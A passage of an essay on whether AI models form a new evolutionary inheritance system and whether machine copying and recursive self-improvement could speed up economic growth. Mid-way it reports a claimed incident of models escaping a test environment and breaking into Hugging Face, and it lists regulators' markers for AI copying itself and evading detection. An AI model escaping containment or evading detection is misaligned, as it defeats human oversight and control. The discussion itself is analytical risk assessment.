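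**Unlimited heredity.** A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 112 billion bits, so the number of possible settings is 2 to the power of 112 billion, which has about 34 billion digits. Nearly all of these settings would produce nonsense, but so would nearly all DNA sequences. A more serious limitation is that a single weight means nothing outside its own network, whereas a word keeps much of its meaning in a new sentence. The "virtually limitless recombination" that Gillings and colleagues attribute to digital information is therefore true of files in general but not of weights.

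**Fidelity.** Gillings and colleagues give copying error rates of about 1 in 10⁴ to 10⁶ for RNA, 1 in 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ for DNA, and 1 in 10⁶ to 10¹⁷ for digital data. At the lowest digital rate, about one copy in 900,000 of the 7-billion-weight model would contain a wrong bit. At the highest, each copy would contain about 112,000 wrong bits, though error correction can lower the rate.

Exact copying preserves what a model already has, but improvements can accumulate only if they also survive later training, which can erase old skills. The family trees on Hugging Face do not show whether improvements survive, and those in the Darwin Gödel Machine were in the agents' code, not in the weights. When a developer trains a new model from random starting weights, the line of weights ends, and the new model can inherit only through text, code and what the developer's staff have learned.

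**Selection on content.** Developers keep the versions of AI models that perform best, and users choose which ones to download. Domesticated seed met this criterion because farmers chose what to sow, so human choice cannot disqualify AI.

Ordinary software also passes all five tests. Computers copy programs exactly, people keep the versions that work, and a program takes effect without a human reader. By these tests, the new inheritance system is digital code that machines can run. It is about as old as electronic computing, and AI models are a recent part of it. This agrees with Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's suggestion in 1999.

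AI does change how improvements enter the store. A programmer has to work out an instruction before writing it down, but training can give a model a skill that nobody has worked out. The five tests don't measure this difference because they cover only whether a change persists after it arises.

### Copying under human control

Some people would still not call this inheritance as long as humans do the copying. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep improving at it.

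That may be a reasonable condition for replacing humanity, but it is too strict for an inheritance system. Modern maize can hardly reproduce without farmers, because its kernels stay on the cob instead of scattering. Farmers also decide which plants have offspring. Yet maize still inherits its traits through DNA. Inheritance can therefore occur under human control, even when people influence which variants spread and can stop the process altogether.

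AI depends on people more than maize does. A maize plant's DNA encodes the enzymes that copy it, whereas a model's weights do not build the chips, power stations and data centres on which the model runs. People pass on most of the knowledge needed to build these through speech, writing and training at work. If that knowledge disappeared, the models would eventually stop running. AI is therefore a dependent inheritance system, like writing, even though it needs no human reader.

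Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could tell when this dependence is weakening. They would check an AI system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has some means of producing variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
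- Rewards, market success or the ability to avoid detection affect which versions survive.
- It has access to an environment, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

The five tests for an inheritance system do not include autonomous copying or access to an environment. A channel that people operate needs neither, but an AI system would need both to evolve out of human control. Rana and Singh also want developers to record each AI system's lineage, which would make it easier to see which traits persist.

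Current evidence on autonomy is mixed. A commenter under *What Does AI Want?* cited the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. This was a serious loss of control over the models, but it would count as feral evolution only if the escape had produced successors that inherited the tendency to escape and that spread because of it.

### Knowledge that no person holds

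Models can pass on more than what people already know, which is a reason not to class them with print. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any grandmaster, so they must evaluate some positions in ways that no player could have taught them. Anyone who copies such a program passes on this ability without having to understand it.

Müller and colleagues also agree with Boudry that people increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour because they cannot follow what happens inside them. The weights can therefore contain skills that nobody could write down. But craftsmen also have such skills, and their apprentices still learn from them. To distinguish AI from earlier channels of inheritance, we need evidence that knowledge new to people can pass between models and accumulate as it does.

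The experiments so far supply separate parts of that evidence. In the work on subliminal learning, the researchers chose the traits themselves, and counting letters is a skill most children have. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents built on improvements made by earlier agents, but programmers could read the code and already knew similar techniques. In the AutoML-Zero project, which The Brighter Side describes, an evolutionary search started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning that people already knew but had not supplied to it.

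None of these experiments traced several generations of models each adding to a discovery that people did not understand. Such a result would be the strongest evidence against Farrell and colleagues' comparison with print.

Such growth is most likely where improvements can be verified without human judgement. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a computer can check whether a program runs. Research on model collapse suggests that, without a check, models that learn only from one another tend to lose information. Claims about history or medicine are much harder to check automatically, so people would probably remain part of the copying cycle for longer in those fields.

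### Whether a new channel needs a new individual

DNA and language both created new inheritance channels without joining separate units into a larger one, so the inheritance definition of growth modes does not require a new individual. But biologists who consider individuality essential would count AI as a major transition only if it became part of something that reproduces as a whole.

Rainey and Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in AI's influence on people's choice of partner, career and education, and in growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. They imagine a future in which people would provide reproduction and energy,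 and AI would be the centre for information.

These signs show influence and dependence, but not that a combination of people and AI reproduces. Schools also affect whom people marry and what work they do. Rainey's example of inherited AI comes closer. Parents already pass on devices, accounts and settings to their children, and he imagines a rule that gives every child an AI system derived from the ones the parents used. Families with more helpful systems might then have more surviving children, whose systems would resemble their parents'. But people replace their software many times in a generation, so a child's system might retain very little from the parents' systems unless the rule specifically protected what was inherited.

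Rainey also warns that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in charge. He thinks people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less alarmed, and notes that many transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life.

Companies might provide a faster route. They do not ordinarily reproduce, but Rainey suggests that they could if an AI system held all of a company's routines, knowledge and training methods. The system could be copied to a new site, where it would recruit people and found a similar company. Competition could then favour the combinations that produced the most successful descendants.

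A restaurant chain already does something similar with a printed manual. Its branches resemble one another, but head office usually sets them up. If one branch finds a better way to work, the next branch to open will not inherit it unless head office changes the manual. For selection to act on companies as Rainey describes, branches would have to found new branches and pass on what they had learned. AI could make this much easier, because copying a branch's system would also copy whatever the system had learned there, including things no manager had noticed.

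## Whether machine inheritance would speed up economic growth

A company could copy everything one branch had learned to the next and still expand slowly, because every branch needs a building, equipment and staff. An economy can be limited in the same way, so if AI is a new inheritance system, it will start a new growth mode only if poor inheritance is what holds growth back today. Writing also gave people a new way to pass on knowledge, but growth did not visibly accelerate.

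### Hanson's forecast

Hanson expects another acceleration whether or not AI causes it. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he predicts that within about ten more doublings of the world economy, or roughly 150 years, a single change will raise the growth rate "by a factor of sixty or more" in the space of a decade. A 60-fold increase would shorten the economy's doubling time from the present 15 years to three months, so it would grow 16-fold in a year. A 240-fold increase, the factor he gives for the start of farming, would shorten the doubling time to about three weeks.

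Hanson bases the timing of the next growth mode on the earlier modes, each of which lasted roughly seven to twenty doublings. Industry has had about thirteen if it began two hundred years ago. So few cases provide only weak evidence about the date and little about the cause. He guesses that the cause will be a faster way to spread innovations, because he thinks such a change caused each of the four earlier accelerations. His candidates include a new kind of language, the direct transfer of brain states, better incentives for spreading innovations, and new forms of social organisation.

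This guess makes him doubt one of his own scenarios. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy that doubles every few weeks or months and is run by human minds copied into software. He still finds this plausible, but he had not based his prediction of such fast growth mainly on better ways to spread innovations, so the scenario would depart from the past pattern.

AI fits the pattern somewhat better. Copying a model's weights transfers a learned skill whole, much like the transfer of brain states on Hanson's list, and everyone who uses the model can have the improvement the same day. But many innovations are in machines, buildings and working habits, which a firm still has to buy or change. Copying a model also adds workers, which may affect growth more than spreading skills does. In that case AI would resemble Hanson's copied minds, and his doubt about them would apply to AI too.

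### Pope's case against a second jump

Some people expect AI to improve abruptly because humans did. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce large brains, and human abilities then outran anything genes had achieved. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that there was a jump but argues that the reason for it does not apply to AI. ("Sharp left turn" is a name for a sudden leap in AI's abilities that existing safety methods fail to keep up with.)

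Pope's explanation is that animals pass on their genes but almost nothing of what they learn. He assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Once humans had culture, some of what they learned survived them. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly, and the jump came when their learning could accumulate across generations.

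AI developers, Pope argues, have no such waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and do not run billions of learning steps only to delete the result. He concedes that they train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so recovering the earlier work would help only a little. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the predecessors together would have used

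1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of the newest model's total. Reusing all of it perfectly would add about 11%.

The figure of 100,000 is less reliable than this calculation because it compares numbers of steps rather than amounts of information. In the earlier example of MacKay's model, one generation of selection with recombination gained about 3,000 bits. If each brain update adds one bit to culture, a person adds about 120,000 bits in a lifetime of that length, or 40 times as much. Many people contribute at once, so the true ratio could be higher, but nobody knows how many bits an update adds.

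A faster channel also need not speed up growth in proportion. By Hanson's figures, the arrival of culture raised the growth rate 120-fold, roughly a thousandth of Pope's ratio. So if machines passed on knowledge a thousand times as fast as people do, the economy would not necessarily grow a thousand times as fast.

### Whether AI has already had its jump

Pope's argument depends on AI already having what culture gave humans. But young zebra finches and primates also learn from their elders, and their abilities have not grown rapidly as a result. Cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last, set humans apart. The corresponding question for AI is whether knowledge builds up from model to model, and the evidence that it does is still incomplete.

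What an AI model learns while working on a task more closely parallels the learning that died with each animal. The model can use anything in its context window, the text it can consult at one time, but what it works out is lost when the session ends unless software saves notes or a developer trains a model on the record. Pope's comparison of computing power omits this kind of learning because it covers only training.

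The AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised a similar point in the comments on Pope's essay. He wrote that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics, but that the language models of 2023 could not keep improving their own weights this way. Another commenter thought developers could usually train a model on what it had worked out while running. Pope answered that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at judging answers than at producing them, as in chess or mathematical proof.

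Developers have since given agents ways to save notes and rewrite their own code, so less of this learning disappears than when Pope wrote. It is unclear how much remains to be gained. Millions of sessions probably contain a lot of repetition, and a person or system has to pick out what is new and correct. Another commenter argued that AI could still get a "boost from culture", perhaps a larger one than early humans got, because it can build on a huge body of existing human knowledge.

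### Mowshowitz's reply

Pope thought progress could still be fast if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out new training data for themselves. He expected either to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than what came before.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He compared an AI that helps to design AI to a human who works out how to train other humans, and an AI that looks for useful data to a society that prepares lessons for its children. These are the processes Pope credits for the human jump. Mowshowitz asked why AI systems that matched human researchers, and ran faster in many parallel copies, would not speed up research by orders of magnitude. Even if automation came gradually, he expected the change to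 take years, which is sudden compared with the centuries of industry and the millennia of farming.

They also disagreed about whether human history is evidence about AI. Mowshowitz argued that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady gains, we would surely expect less of AI. Pope replied that if the human jump was 99% likely given a general tendency towards jumps, and also 99% likely without one because culture had arrived, then the jump is no evidence either way about whether the tendency exists.

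Pope's logic is sound, but it requires great confidence in his explanation. If culture by itself made the jump only 50% likely, observing the jump would roughly double the odds of a general tendency. Researchers still disagree about when cumulative culture began and what set it off, so 99% seems too high. Even so, we can't infer from a doubling of the odds how strongly AI research feeds back on itself. Mowshowitz's question about parallel copies is more useful, and the answer depends on what research needs besides researchers.

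### What perfect copying leaves scarce

Another comment on Pope's essay gives the example of a person who takes a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. The experiment itself, a training run, takes three weeks in either case. Averaged over both design and running time, the chance of success per day is 1.8% for the person and 3.6% for the AI. The AI thinks much faster but is only twice as productive. A laboratory could run many experiments at once, but it would need more computers or equipment.

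Each added researcher also speeds up research less than the one before. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the economist Phil Trammell imagines engineers trying to speed up an assembly line. No matter how many engineers there are, they can make only so much progress in five minutes. He attributes part of this limit to slow communication between brains, and notes that language, writing and the internet have each eased it. Larger AI systems might ease it much further by holding a whole project in one mind. Better communication could then speed up research directly, by letting more of it happen at once.

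Automating one task may bring no gain while a related task still needs a person. Trammell takes an example from Pamela Mishkin, an OpenAI researcher who had to email him about an economic model and then discuss it on a video call. A language model might have written the email faster, but she would have needed time to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. Output might therefore barely change as AI learns one task after another, then rise quickly once it can do all the tasks in a job.

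### A worked case

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in September 2025, separate two things that AI might do: take over research, or take over production. In the research model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

L^λ / A^β

L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

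Technology grows at a steady rate g only if growth in the number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. If the number of researchers grows with population at a rate n, then βg = λn, so g = (λ/β)n. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of one third for λ/β, so with population growth of 1% a year, technology grows by 0.33% a year.

Now suppose that machines do all the research while production still needs people. The number of machines grows with output, at g + n, because a richer economy can build more of them. The condition becomes βg = λ(g + n), which gives

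g = λn / (β − λ)

With the same estimates, this is n/2, or 0.5% a year. Although research no longer needs any people, long-run growth in technology is only 50% faster than before. If developers ran copies of only the best researcher, λ/β might be about three fifths, and growth would reach 1.5% a year, still far below sixty times the old rate.

Growth could be much faster for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the chips' total capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Five more years at that pace would allow 640 million virtual researchers. This surge in research might lead to machines that could automate production as well.

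Automating production has a much larger effect. Machines can then build more machines, and growth depends mainly on what they cannot make, such as land. If technology grows at a rate g and capital earns a share a of all income, output grows at

g / (1 − a)

Capital now earns about 33% of income. If machines replaced labour and land kept 5%, capital would earn 95%. With g at 1%, growth would rise from 1.5% a year to 20%, about a thirteenfold increase. The same increase would cut a 15-year doubling time to a little over a year. To reach Hanson's factor of 60, land's share would have to be about 1.1%, or technology would also have to improve faster.

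If machines take over both research and production, growth keeps accelerating in most versions of the model until natural resources run short. This would look more like Roodman's single accelerating curve than another of Hanson's steps, because a growth mode, by definition, has a roughly steady growth rate.

The mechanism resembles the feedback between ideas and population in Kremer's model. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this feedback broke down around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI systems could restore it by taking the place of the extra people. Davidson considers growth above 30% a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He is cautious partly because a few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back the rest of the economy.

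None of these equations contains a term for inheritance. Robots with fixed skills that never learned from one another would have the same effect, as long as they could do all the work and build more of themselves. Inheritance matters because it makes skilled machines cheap. A person needs about twenty years of upbringing and education, whereas a new computer can receive a trained model in minutes. A skill then has to be learned just once, and only the hardware limits how many workers have it.

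Even then, the models might run out of new knowledge to pass on. Trammell and Korinek point out that research may also depend on what people learn by producing and selling things. Researchers cannot work out from old records how a new factory will perform, however many of them there are or however able they are. If useful data grow only as fast as the economy, perfect copying would spread existing knowledge quickly, but new knowledge would still accumulate slowly.

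### Evidence from 2026

Economists and AI companies now have some evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback could keep accelerating without more people or computers. They write the condition as

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

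- a is how much faster researchers improve algorithms when the existing algorithms are 1% more efficient.
- b is how much faster they improve them when AI is 1% more capable.
- c is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms are 1% more efficient.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.5. The sum is 0.9, so progress slows down unless someone adds people or computers. If b rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement can still end the acceleration later by lowering b or c.

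To apply this condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that to sustain an acceleration, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes researchers about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the 15% threshold. The feedback is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they think it has been getting stronger.

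Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI engineers gain from AI, and such reports can be badly wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detailed questions, and noted that people answering similar surveys had judged their own gains poorly. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before machines did all of it.

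Anthropic has published other figures since. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the new constraint, which Anthropic describes as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. This law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

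speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times as fast it has become. If writing code took half of a project's time and is now ten times as fast, the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder reports that Anthropic can imagine companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000. By Amdahl's law, that hundredfold gain is possible only if everything AI does not speed up took less than 1% of the original time.

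In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The share is also only a weak guide to speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

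*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. In AI research, the number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, an improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 its effect dies away. For example, if the number is 0.6, a 1% improvement leads to another of 0.6% in the next model, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total gain of 2.5%. At 0.9 the total would be 10%, and above 1 it would have no limit. The number depends partly on how well improvements pass to successor systems, so better inheritance could push it past 1 even if no single model became much more capable.

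### How a new growth mode would show

A new growth mode would have to appear as a lasting increase in the growth rate of world output. At 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, the economy would double every 2.6 years. That is nearly six times as fast as in the industrial mode, but only a tenth of the speedup Hanson predicts. One such year could be a recovery from a war or a slump, but three doublings in about eight years would be hard to explain that way.

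Output statistics could also be misleading. Trammell gives the example of an economy that has only horses. Doubling the horses doubles measured consumption, but no number of horses would make their owner as well off as a middle-class American today. A single output figure is therefore a poor measure of the gains from new kinds of goods, and AI might produce many such goods. Physical quantities such as energy use and the number of new factories would be a useful check.

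Scores on capability tests are a much poorer guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic says that public tests of this kind cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. A higher score also doesn't show where the improvement came from, since developers could have achieved it with a larger training run and no help from earlier models.

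Technical progress can be very fast without economic growth speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Yet Trammell and Korinek found no sign in data up to 2025 that economic growth was rising or that investment in information technology was coming to dominate the economy. One possibility Cunningham and colleagues consider is that the gains from better algorithms were concentrated in narrow abilities.

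The table compares what different observations could tell us.

| Observation | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on capability tests | Models can do more | Whether they inherited the ability or developers used more computing power |
| Each capability point raises AI research productivity by 15% or more | AI research may be able to keep accelerating | Whether other industries benefit |
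| Successive models keep adding to knowledge they inherit | Machine inheritance is cumulative | Whether the knowledge raises output |
| Labour's share of income falls while investment in machines soars | Machines are replacing workers in production | Whether growth will reach a new steady rate |
| World output doubles every few years, several times in a row | A new growth mode has begun | Whether inheritance caused it |

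Trammell and Korinek warn that ordinary economic data might give almost no notice of an acceleration led by AI research, as with the new mode in Hanson's example. The lack of a change in output today is therefore weak evidence against one in the next few years. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Researchers could use these figures to detect stronger feedback before it reached the rest of the economy.

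They would still not separate inheritance from cheap labour. An experiment could do so by giving two groups of AI systems the same computers and research problems. One group could build on its predecessors' weights, notes and code, while the other would restart each generation from the same original model. If the first group's lead grew with every generation, inheritance would be compounding. If the lead stayed constant, the models would be passing on useful knowledge without adding much to it. Economists could then look for the same difference between firms, as Dittmar did between cities with and without a press.
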